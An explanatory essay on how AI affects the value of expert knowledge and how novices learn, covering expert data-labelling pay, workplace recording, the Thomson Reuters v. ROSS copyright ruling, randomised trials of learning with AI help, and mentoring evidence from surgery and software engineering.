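Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies as evidence that firms centralise when they can. In the 1980s the company used an expert system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest firms' share of American retail has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of that rise happened before language models existed, so it supports the general argument about information technology better than the specific one about tacit knowledge.

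Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that the parties agree on whichever arrangement produces the most in total. A manager might accept central ownership if the chain paid enough for the knowledge beforehand. Without that payment, the total could rise while the manager's share fell from $50,000 to $10,000, as in the café example, and the manager would do better to withhold the knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't model the choice to withhold it, although they warn that people may lose bargaining power and have less reason to build skills.

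### Could AI help the café manager instead?

The economist Avi Goldfarb argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, that AI could equally move decisions away from the centre. Much tacit knowledge, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, is at headquarters, while a franchise manual already covers many local decisions. A café owner who could get headquarters' skills from AI might not need headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig partly concede this, but reply that the centre still has the advantage if coordination matters enough. Headquarters also has a practical advantage because it usually receives sales records from every café, while café owners rarely see its files.

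Goldfarb adds that AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a department, and that access may spread quickly. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. These points hold for general models that anyone can subscribe to, but much less for a model that a bank trains on its own loan files and does not share.

Even where Goldfarb is right, the expert may not benefit. A manager who leaves to open a café with a model's help will compete with others who have the same help. The objections show that power need not move to large firms, but what experts know could still lose its value.

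### What experts are paid

AI developers don't employ many doctors or lawyers, so they often buy expertise by the hour through recruitment companies. Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* describes the work as writing questions with ideal answers, writing rubrics and correcting a model's attempts. One of these companies, Mercor, reached a valuation of $10 billion in October 2025. It said it had more than 30,000 experts and paid them over $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. It was offering legal experts $90 to $120 an hour and family doctors in Ireland $160 to $185. A competitor, Surge AI, said some of its experts earned up to $500 an hour.

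A year later, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). But rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks advertisements on the companies' job boards. On 4 December 2026, it found a typical rate of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. People may earn less than these advertised rates suggest if the work is irregular.

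An hourly rate pays for the expert's time, but the developer can use the result in every copy of the model. It may still be sensible for a lawyer to accept. If thousands of other lawyers know the same things, one lawyer's refusal will not keep that knowledge out of the model, and somebody else will get the money. A partner who alone knows how a client behaves under pressure has more reason to refuse, because refusing would keep that knowledge out. This market will therefore probably be better at collecting what many experts know than what only a few do.

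Some experts do not expect to lose anything. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who works with Mercor, tests models on cases that were puzzling in practice, and told Fast Company that this was not training a replacement. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) takes the opposite view. Chiao had already agreed to do the work, so Chiao's opinion is a poor guide to what experts who refused would say.

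Real work is more useful to developers than invented exercises, because it contains complications that nobody would think to invent. A Mercor advertisement, reproduced in AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, offered geophysicists $80 to $90 an hour to design and review tests of AI models on real mineral exploration data. But professionals often have no right to share their old files. A geological survey, for instance, may belong to the mining company that paid for it. Mercor tells applicants for a less specialised job, in *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, that they will have no access to confidential or proprietary information.

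A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by hiring people instead of asking for their files. OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 100 former Wall Street bankers to teach its models at least entry-level financial analysis. A former banker can build a new spreadsheet the way the bank would, without bringing any of the bank's own.

### Recording people at work

Employers can get real work more easily, from their own staff, and they have a reason to want it. O'Connor describes a test at the investment firm Bridgewater in which general-purpose models correctly identified the news and documents relevant to its investments only about half the time.

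In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models. Meta said that agents for everyday computer tasks need real examples of people using computers, and that it would use the data for nothing else. More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the tool. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a BBC report cited in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026).

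That concession gives employees some control over what the model learns. An employee could pause the recording during their most skilled work, though it is unclear from the BBC's report whether anyone does. Keystrokes and clicks would miss much of that skill anyway, since they show what a person did but not what they had just heard in a meeting.

Workers may also doubt an employer's promises because of how other employers have used such records. In *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, Bussewitz (2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked the length of appointments and then asked for shorter ones. The pharmacist's patients had chronic conditions, and many needed an interpreter. A worker with that experience has little reason to volunteer more data.

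### What the law protects

Copyright protects what experts write, but not the skill they use to write it. A US appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled on the use of expert writing as training data in September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. The start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a rival that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to write the questions.

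In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court that copyright covered the headnotes and that ROSS's copying was not fair use, the exception that allows some copying without permission. The ruling concerned 2,243 headnotes. According to ABA Journal, Thomson Reuters had complained about 21,787, and the trial judge left the rest for a trial. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court reasoned that editors showed the small amount of creativity copyright requires when they decided which issue each headnote would cover and how much background to include. The court called training an AI on the headnotes to compete with Westlaw "minimally transformative at best".

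A headnote therefore contains an expert's judgement about what matters in a case, and copyright protects that judgement as the expert wrote it. The court opinions are not copyrighted, and ROSS had about ten million of them. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* reports that Thomson Reuters argued ROSS could have built its product from these alone. If ROSS had paid former Westlaw editors to read the opinions and write new questions, copyright would probably not have stopped it.

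The editors' contracts might have forbidden them to disclose confidential information or work for a competitor, although the law in many places limits how far an employer can restrict the use of someone's general skill. Thomson Reuters also sued ROSS for interfering with a contract, but the appeal did not cover that claim.

None of this gives the experts much protection. In the US, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its staff write for their jobs, so the winner was Thomson Reuters rather than its editors. The company had already used the headnotes to train its own AI search tool. Copyright also does not cover a way of working. If a bank recorded its senior lender's phone calls and trained a model to ask the same questions, the lender could not claim copyright in that method of questioning.

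Lawyers disagree about what the ruling means for language models. ROSS's tool only returned existing passages, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court took care to point this out. Madigan (2026) thinks the reasoning also threatens developers of generative AI, as he explains in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express an idea. The doctrine matters for expertise because many professional rules are short, and if only a few sentences can state a rule accurately, holding the copyright in those sentences comes close to owning the rule.

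### Who should get the benefit

Experts can argue that they paid for their skill, through tuition fees and years of low wages, because they expected its scarcity to repay them later. A model that learns from their work makes the skill less scarce. Hourly pay only partly answers this argument, because it compensates the lawyer who writes rubrics but not the lawyers who did no such work, whose fees the finished model may also reduce. Employers can reply that they paid for the skill too, by employing juniors who were not yet worth their salaries.

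When expertise is scarce, clients pay more for it, and those who cannot afford it go without. The customer-support tool helped new agents catch up sooner, and customers were no less satisfied. Goldfarb gives the example of a restaurant owner who could use AI to forecast demand and manage stock, which used to require the resources of a large company.

How much novices and customers gain depends on who owns the model. If several developers sell similar models, competition should pass much of the benefit on to users, but an employer with its own private model can keep the benefit. In the café example, the chain collects the $40,000 a year that the manager loses, and customers pay the same for their coffee. Wider access is therefore a better argument for general models than for private ones.

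Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention several ways of sharing the gains, without endorsing any. One is to treat data as labour and pay the people who supply it. Another is a universal dividend, which would also reach the lawyers who lost income without supplying any data.

### What reluctant experts leave out

An expert can withhold knowledge without lying. The lawyer who wrote the five-point rubric for the supply contract might have known that the client should not sign, and left that out. The rubric would look the same if the lawyer had not known. Experts have the most reason to withhold knowledge that few others have, so a second expert is unlikely to supply what the first left out.

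Recording people at work solves only part of this problem. The bank's senior lender could keep calling applicants from a private phone and write down only the decision.

Neither Brynjolfsson and Hitzig nor Goldfarb measured how much experts withhold. The interviews with surgeons did measure omissions, but those surgeons had no obvious reason to hide anything, so the results show what willing experts fail to say. A company could estimate how much experts withhold deliberately by promising a random half of them a share of the model's earnings, then asking both halves to write rubrics for the same cases. If the rubrics from the half promised a share were better at identifying good work, the difference would probably reflect both knowledge the others had withheld and extra effort for the money.

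## What experiments find when novices learn with AI help

Even if a model contained everything experts know, a junior could use it every day and learn none of it. Suppose two trainee bookkeepers spend a month looking for errors in companies' accounts. One uses a model and finds 90% of the errors, while the other works alone and finds 60%. The next month both work alone, and the one who had used the model finds 50% while the other finds 65%. The first month's figures measure assisted performance, which matters to an employer who needs the accounts checked, but only the second month's figures measure what the trainees learned.

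Most studies of AI at work measure how people perform only while they have AI help. The outages in customer support gave a little evidence of how people perform without it, but only by accident. Several teams have now run randomised trials that test people after the AI help ends. Some found that the help had harmed learning, and others found that it had improved it.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

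Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the trial closest to professional work, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people, mostly freelance or professional programmers, who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and a random half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution.

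Straight afterwards, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, which supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Both figures are large for half an hour's work. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance.

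The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had more practice at it. Those programmers typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with the assistant. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so the programmers had to understand it better to continue.

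Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to the library but not to the profession. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. However, only four people had been coding for three years or less, so the trial provides little evidence about real beginners.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted most of those with the assistant into six groups.

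| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
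| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last three groups learned about as much as people without AI, or more. The first and last groups both let the assistant write the code, but the last group spent about four and a half minutes longer and used the assistant to check their understanding. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

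These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. People who already partly understand a subject can ask better questions about it more easily, so the table may partly reflect who was already good at programming. Participants also received a flat fee of $150 and instructions to finish as fast as possible, so delegating everything was a sensible choice. A junior with a deadline is in a similar position, but one who must maintain the code for the next year has more reason to understand it.

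There is little evidence about other professionals. Shen and Tamkin describe an earlier study by Wiles and colleagues, in which AI enabled consultants without technical training to do data science. The consultants could no longer do this work once they lost the AI, which the researchers compared to an exoskeleton.

### Maths practice, with and without the answers

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 on nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem. Some classes practised with their books and notes, some with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, and some with a tutoring version that gave hints but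 had instructions never to reveal the full solution.

In one problem, pupils had to find the equation of the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The ordinary version would usually give the answer to a pupil who asked for it. The tutoring version would first ask what the pupil had tried, and might then ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

During practice, pupils with books averaged 28%. Those with the ordinary version scored 48% higher than that, and those with the tutoring version 127% higher. In the exam that followed, which pupils took alone, those who had practised with books averaged 32%. Those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than that, a difference of about 5 percentage points, and those who had used the tutoring version did not score measurably higher or lower than the book group.

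The ordinary version gave the right answer only 51% of the time, so it might have taught pupils faulty methods. Bastani and colleagues tested this by checking whether pupils did especially badly on exam questions whose practice versions GPT-4 tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. They found no clear sign of this. The more likely explanation is that pupils copied answers without working through the problems, since their most common message just asked for the answer.

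AI help also narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, much as it had among support agents. But in the exam, the gap was no narrower than among pupils who had used books. So when a tool brings juniors' work closer to seniors', an employer can't assume that the juniors' abilities have moved closer too.

The pupils misjudged how the AI had affected their learning. Those with the ordinary version did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it.

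### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 American adults in all. People worked through fraction problems or reading-comprehension questions, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions. After 10 to 15 minutes at most, the researchers removed the AI without warning and everyone tried three more problems.

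In the first experiment, participants given AI help earlier solved 57% of the final fraction problems, compared with 74% for the others. This gap overstated the harm because the researchers had removed participants who could not solve a few easy problems during practice, and AI had helped some weak participants pass that filter. When the researchers tested everyone beforehand in a second experiment, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the third experiment, on reading, the scores were 76% against 89%.

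People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems, even though a wrong answer carried no penalty. They skipped 20% against 11% in the first experiment and 8% against 1% in the third, but the difference in the second was small enough to be chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone starts to feel slow. People may also never find out what they can do by themselves. Because pay did not depend on the answers, these experiments can't show whether someone would give up as easily with a manager waiting for the result.

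In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said that they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the comparison group, which had no AI. But the people who asked for hints may have been more able or more determined to begin with, so their score doesn't show that hints are harmless. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, although they had worked alone, just like the comparison group. They must have been more able or more determined in some way that the easy first test did not pick up.

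### When an answer is always available

A junior who knows that they don't know something can ask a senior. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that AI advice can make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as what vehicle a character drives, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose questions that the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

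In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, and those who could ask the model declined 3% of the time. In another, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one helped only a little. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of these stakes before every question, those with AI declined 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

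None of this measures learning, because nobody took a later test without AI. The questions were also a trap, and accepting advice is more sensible when it is usually right. Catrinescu (2026) argues in *The Capability Transfer* that even good advice could harm juniors over a career. Each decision to accept it may be reasonable, but together these decisions remove the practice that develops expertise.

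### Better writing from less effort

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that AI help improved learning, unlike the experiments described so far, in which it looked harmful or at best neutral. The researchers taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as making a text easy to read, then split them into three groups. One group rewrote a poor cover letter alone, a second did so with an AI tool that instantly revised text according to the five principles, and a third did not practise. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

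The people who practised with AI made only about a quarter as many keystrokes during practice as those who practised alone, yet they wrote better letters when tested afterwards and again the next day. By then, people who had practised alone did no better than people who had not practised.

A further experiment suggested why. People who only looked at an AI-improved letter, without further practice, learned as much as those who used the tool. They seem to have learned from a good example, which the people practising alone never saw.

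Lira and colleagues also compared the tool with human experts, in an experiment with 2,997 people. Forty-nine professional editors, with an average of 25 years' experience, revised people's practice letters and gave personal feedback. People who had used the AI tool later wrote higher-scoring letters than those who had worked with an editor. But the scores measured how closely a letter followed the five principles the tool was built to apply. When other people chose which applicants they would rather interview, the two groups did equally well. As with the partner's advice and the five-point rubric, the editors may have taught something valuable that the scores did not measure.

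### Learning a new subject

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested something closer to a junior's first week on an unfamiliar topic. It gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about carbon capture, gene editing or blockchain and write an essay. Some could use AI, including a GPT-4o account already open on their computer, and about two-thirds of that group did.

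Students who had been free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%, on a test without AI immediately afterwards. Some students broke the rules during this test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 5.1 points ahead. Their essays had been hardly any better while they had AI, but the ones they wrote without it a week later were clearer and more relevant to the question. They had spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching.

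Here too, the results seemed to depend on what students asked AI to do. Those who used it mainly for explanations kept their gains on the test, while those who had it write for them produced better essays only while they had access to it. But as in the programming trial, the students had chosen how to use it.

The largest gain came from an AI tutor designed for a particular course. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024) studied 194 physics students at Harvard over two weeks in autumn 2023. Each student learned one topic from the tutor and another in a class with experienced instructors, and took tests before and after each lesson. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor as in class. The result is more impressive because the course was already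 well taught. But the study compared a carefully built tutor with a class, so it doesn't show what students would have learned from an ordinary chatbot.

Some evidence also covers professional skills, though it comes from people who have not yet entered the profession. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies of simulated surgery with 268 participants. Experts rated participants' technique slightly higher after AI tutoring than after instruction from a human expert, but the evidence is weak, according to the review. A similar review, *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, includes a trial with 124 medical students that found no significant difference between AI and human instruction.

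### What the help replaced

The table compares how well people performed alone after working or practising with AI help or without it. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A loss of 0.2 would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 down about 8 places, and a loss of 0.74 about 27.

| Trial | People and task | AI help | Time of test | Difference |
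|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers, new library | GPT-4o chat | At once | −0.74 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils, maths | GPT-4 chat | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same trial | GPT-4, hints only | Same session | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 adults, fractions | GPT-5 | At once | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | 168 adults, reading | GPT-5 | At once | −0.42 |
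| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates, new topic | Mainly GPT-4o | At once | +0.27 |
| Lira and colleagues | 2,238 adults, cover letters | Rewriting tool | At once | +0.38 |
| Lira and colleagues | Same trial | Rewriting tool | Next day | +0.41 |

Whether novices learn more or less with AI help seems to depend on how useful the skipped effort would have been. Someone rewriting a cover letter alone gets no sign of what is wrong with it. Programmers working alone could run their code and see it fail, and in the fractions experiments everyone saw the correct solution after a mistake, so AI replaced practice that was teaching people something. The choice of model does not explain the results, since GPT-4o appears in trials with losses and with gains. Effort alone does not explain them either, because the people practising cover letters with AI worked less and learned more. The usefulness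 of the skipped effort fits the results better, but no trial has tested this explanation directly by varying only the feedback.

It also matters how much of the method a person can see in the finished work. A reader can see most of what makes a cover letter good, such as short sentences and a clear layout, and can copy it. The answer to the geometry problem, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, shows none of the steps that lead to it. Professional work is often more like the equation. The consultant's letter, for example, leaves out much of what led to its conclusion. A junior who studies a model's finished work may therefore learn the form of a good legal letter much sooner than the judgement behind it.

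Correcting one's own errors probably also helps, though the evidence is weaker. Programmers without AI made more errors and did better at debugging, but they also differed from the others in many other ways. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who put more effort into solving logic puzzles on their own improved more. How often they asked AI for help made no difference once the researchers accounted for effort and initial ability. This suggests that juniors can ask a model many questions without harm if they keep thinking about the problem themselves.

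Misplaced confidence is less likely to be the main cause. The Turkish pupils overestimated what they had learned, but the programmers with AI reported learning less than those without it, and some admitted that they had been "lazy". They learned less despite being aware of it. False confidence may do more damage afterwards, by giving people no reason to go back and learn what they missed.

### Tools that hold back

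Teachers have long had to decide when to help and when to let a learner struggle, which *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) calls the assistance dilemma. The trial of the tutoring version of GPT-4 shows that withholding answers can prevent harm, but the tutor also had correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so the trial does not isolate the effect of withholding. The tutor also did not raise exam scores. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that the team had used fairly simple instructions, and a better design might do more.

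A driving experiment shows that assistance can teach people as well as improve their immediate performance. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) describes 60 learners who practised parallel parking and racing in a simulator, with software that shared control of the car. One version guided learners towards situations they could learn from instead of just correcting their driving. Their unassisted driving improved up to seven times as much as it did with standard assistance, and they had half as many collisions as people who practised alone. However, the software was not a language model, and a car gives quicker feedback than a contract does.

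However, withholding answers is not always right. In the cover-letter experiments, learners improved because they saw the finished text. It would make more sense for a tool to show complete examples when learners can see the method in them, and to ask for the learner's own attempt when they can't.

Such tools also work only if people use them. The Turkish school had staff in the room to stop pupils opening other websites. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, roughly 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though their careers didn't depend on the result. An employer that gives juniors a tool that offers hints would have to expect some of them to get the answer from another model.

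### From half an hour to several years

All the losses in the table appeared in tests that people took almost immediately. These losses may grow with years of AI use or disappear by the next day. Lira and colleagues retested people, as did Contractor and Reyes, and most of the gains in their trials lasted a day or a week. This does not show that gains last longer than losses, because the trials that found losses included no later test. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting loss.

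The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant link between a study's length and the effect of AI. The finding is only mildly reassuring about careers, because even a long study in higher education is short compared with a lawyer's or doctor's training.

The trials also leave out the possibility that juniors might learn more with AI because they get through more work. Suppose a junior learns 60% as much from each contract reviewed with AI as from one reviewed alone, but reviews twice as many. Over a year the junior learns 20% more (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). If the junior learns only 40% as much from each contract, the total is 20% lower. Most of these trials gave everyone the same tasks, so they can help to estimate how much a person learns from each task, but not how many more tasks a junior would do with AI. In the programming trial,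 AI saved too little time to allow much extra practice.

Newer tools may be worse for learning than the ones in these trials. The programmers used a chat assistant, so they had to describe what they wanted and put the code in the right place. An agent can carry out the whole task, and Shen and Tamkin expect this to give people even less reason to think. However, a working junior returns to the same kind of problem for months and may have to explain it to a client. Someone who learned nothing about Trio while first using it might still learn it a few days later, when the program breaks.

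### Skills that people may no longer need

Losing a skill does not matter much if nobody needs it. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer can easily get AI to correct the details. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts because people need these skills to supervise AI. That need may shrink too, since the programmers who kept asking the assistant to fix their code finished both tasks even though they scored only 24% on the quiz.

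Bastani and colleagues argued that pupils needed to learn maths because they had to check an unreliable model. GPT-4 got almost half of their practice problems wrong in 2023, but current models are far better at school maths, so the argument is now weaker for that subject. It remains strong where a mistake is hard to spot, as with a contract review that covers every clause but recommends the wrong decision.

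Liu and colleagues give a different reason for learning fractions: people who don't understand them will struggle with algebra. Routine contract review may likewise prepare junior lawyers for harder work, even if a model could do it for them. Kestin and colleagues are more hopeful about saving time on the basics. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), they suggest that AI could introduce a topic before class and leave more class time for advanced problem-solving.

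Both views could be right about different tasks. To find out which view applies to contracts, researchers would have to test whether lawyers who skipped the routine reading later gave worse advice. These trials tested people mainly on the skill or subject they had just practised, so they cannot show whether missing the basics makes later skills harder to learn.

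## What juniors get from seniors besides answers

Most of those trials compared learning with AI to learning alone or from a book. Juniors at work have usually also had a senior colleague to learn from. Besides answers, the senior gives the junior corrections they didn't ask for, a chance to see difficult cases, growing responsibility, a sense of what good work is and why it matters, and sometimes a recommendation. Researchers have measured some of these well and others hardly at all.

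### Surgeons who could operate alone

In traditional open surgery, a senior surgeon needs another person's help for most of the operation. That person is usually a resident, a doctor training as a surgeon, who learns by helping. Surgical robots removed the need for this help. The robot makes no decisions of its own, but it has four arms that hold instruments, and the surgeon controls all of them from a console about 15 feet from the patient.

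*Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (Beane, 2018) describes two years of watching open and robotic surgery at five hospitals and interviewing surgeons and residents at 13 more. *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) puts the observation at 478 hours. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) follows one resident through open and robotic prostate surgery. She led the open operation, with the surgeon's hands beside hers. With the robot, she would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes out of four hours. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

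The surgeons had a good reason for this. A resident is slower and makes more mistakes, so the patient spends longer under anaesthetic and bleeds more. That was equally true of open surgery, but there the surgeon had no choice but to involve the resident.

Seniors normally hand over responsibility in small steps, but the surgical robot left few steps between watching and operating. A surgeon who disliked what a resident was doing could take back control by tapping a screen. One resident told Beane that after a correction in open surgery "you're still working", but at the console you just sat and thought about what you did wrong.

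Residents could still watch difficult cases, often from a second console. But a senior surgeon said that "watching a movie doesn't make you an actor," and most residents did not learn to operate by watching.

A minority of residents did learn, by methods that Beane's paper *Shadow Learning* (2018) describes as bending the rules. Some concentrated on robotic surgery from medical school onwards and neglected their general training. Some spent long hours on simulators or studied recordings of experts. Others looked for operations with little supervision. Urology residents, for example, rotated into departments where the senior surgeons knew the robot less well. Those surgeons were less able to spot faults in the residents' work, so they let the residents operate and even asked them for advice.

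These methods left other residents with less practice, because surgeons gave more console time to residents who were already good. Residents who had not learned robotic surgery still finished their training with the legal right to perform it.

Beane's observations and interviews are strong evidence of how little residents operated, but weaker evidence of how much skill they lost, because Beane didn't test their skill or measure patients' results. Hospitals may also have improved their training since. *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* cites a 2022 article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum as finding the same problem, but Beane wrote both.

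Beane summarises research by Callen Anthony in which junior analysts at an investment bank had a similar experience. Software collected financial data on companies, the juniors passed its reports to senior partners, and the partners valued the companies without involving the juniors. One group ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. The work took longer and contained mistakes that were hard to catch, but the juniors learned how to run a whole valuation. The group also discovered that software packages they had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

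### A ten-minute walk

Juniors can keep all of their work and still lose much of what they get from seniors. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) studied software engineers at a large American online retailer in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, using data from 2019 to 2024. On average, the engineers were 29 years old and had been at the company for only 1.4 years.

Colleagues had to review an engineer's code and write comments on it before it could go live, so juniors got correction without asking for it. Before the pandemic, engineers whose whole team sat in one building received 23.9% more comments on each piece of code than engineers whose team was split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart, even though the comments were typed and could be written from either building.

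The teams might have differed in other ways, so Emanuel and colleagues looked at what happened when the offices closed in 2020 and everyone was equally far apart. The gap shrank to 7.1%. Comparing each engineer before and after, they estimate that losing their neighbours reduced the comments engineers received by 18.3%, or about 1.5 for each piece of code. Comments from people outside the team, whose distance had not changed in the same way, showed no such drop. The lost comments were also more helpful than average, according to software trained on other engineers' ratings.

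About half of the loss was in reviewers' first comments and half in the exchanges that followed. Engineers who sat together asked 48.4% more follow-up questions while the offices were open. Engineers seem to find it easier to question a comment when its writer sits nearby.

Most of the loss in feedback came from short distances. Engineers a ten-minute walk from a teammate got no more feedback than those on teams spread across the country. People who sat in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback if even one teammate was elsewhere, because the whole team then held its meetings by video.

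The youngest and newest engineers lost the most feedback, while those who were neither young nor new to the company had no measurable loss. Women lost 3.7 comments per piece of code and men lost 1.0, partly because women asked fewer people for feedback when they couldn't ask in person.

The later results matter more than the increase in comments because they help show whether engineers learned from them. When the company asked people to come in three days a week, engineers whose teammates shared their office became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug, relative to those with distant teammates. Overall, 3.5% of changes contained a serious bug. The improvement was about twice as large for younger and newer engineers.

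The benefit also seems to have lasted after people stopped sitting together. While everyone was working from home, engineers who had sat with their team wrote better code than those who had not, and the gap was wider for those who had sat with their team for longer. Each month, 1.2% of the engineers who had sat with their team left for what they called a better job, compared with 0.9% of the others. By the end of the office closure, almost a quarter of them had done so, compared with a sixth of the others. Their pay at the retailer was no higher, so other employers seem to have valued the training more than the retailer did.

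These engineers weren't assigned to teams at random, though whether a team sat together often depended on whether there was a free desk nearby. The long-term comparisons are less certain because there is no way to compare the same engineer's code quality before and after the closure. Even so, this is the best evidence that juniors gain lasting skill from sitting near seniors. But helping juniors took up seniors' time, and seniors wrote less code when they sat near their teams.

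### Advice that nobody asks for

*Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) tested why juniors don't go to good colleagues for advice, even when that advice could help them. The study took place at an American company whose agents sell television, phone and internet services to people who call in. Calls went to agents at random, but an agent better than three-quarters of colleagues still earned about 48% more from each call than one better than only a quarter.

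For four weeks in 2017, the researchers paired 653 agents. Some pairs got a worksheet with instructions for each partner to describe a difficult call, ask the other for advice and write it down. Others got a bonus if their joint sales rose, some got both, and a comparison group got neither. Revenue per call rose by 24% among pairs with worksheets and by 13% among those with only the bonus.

Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, agents who had used the worksheets were still selling 18% to 21% more than the comparison groups, while the effect of the bonus had disappeared. (The abstract of the published *Workplace Knowledge Flows* gives the gain as more than 15%.) It seems that the bonus made people try harder for a month, while the conversations taught them something. Weak sellers paired with strong ones gained the most, and the strong sellers' results didn't suffer.

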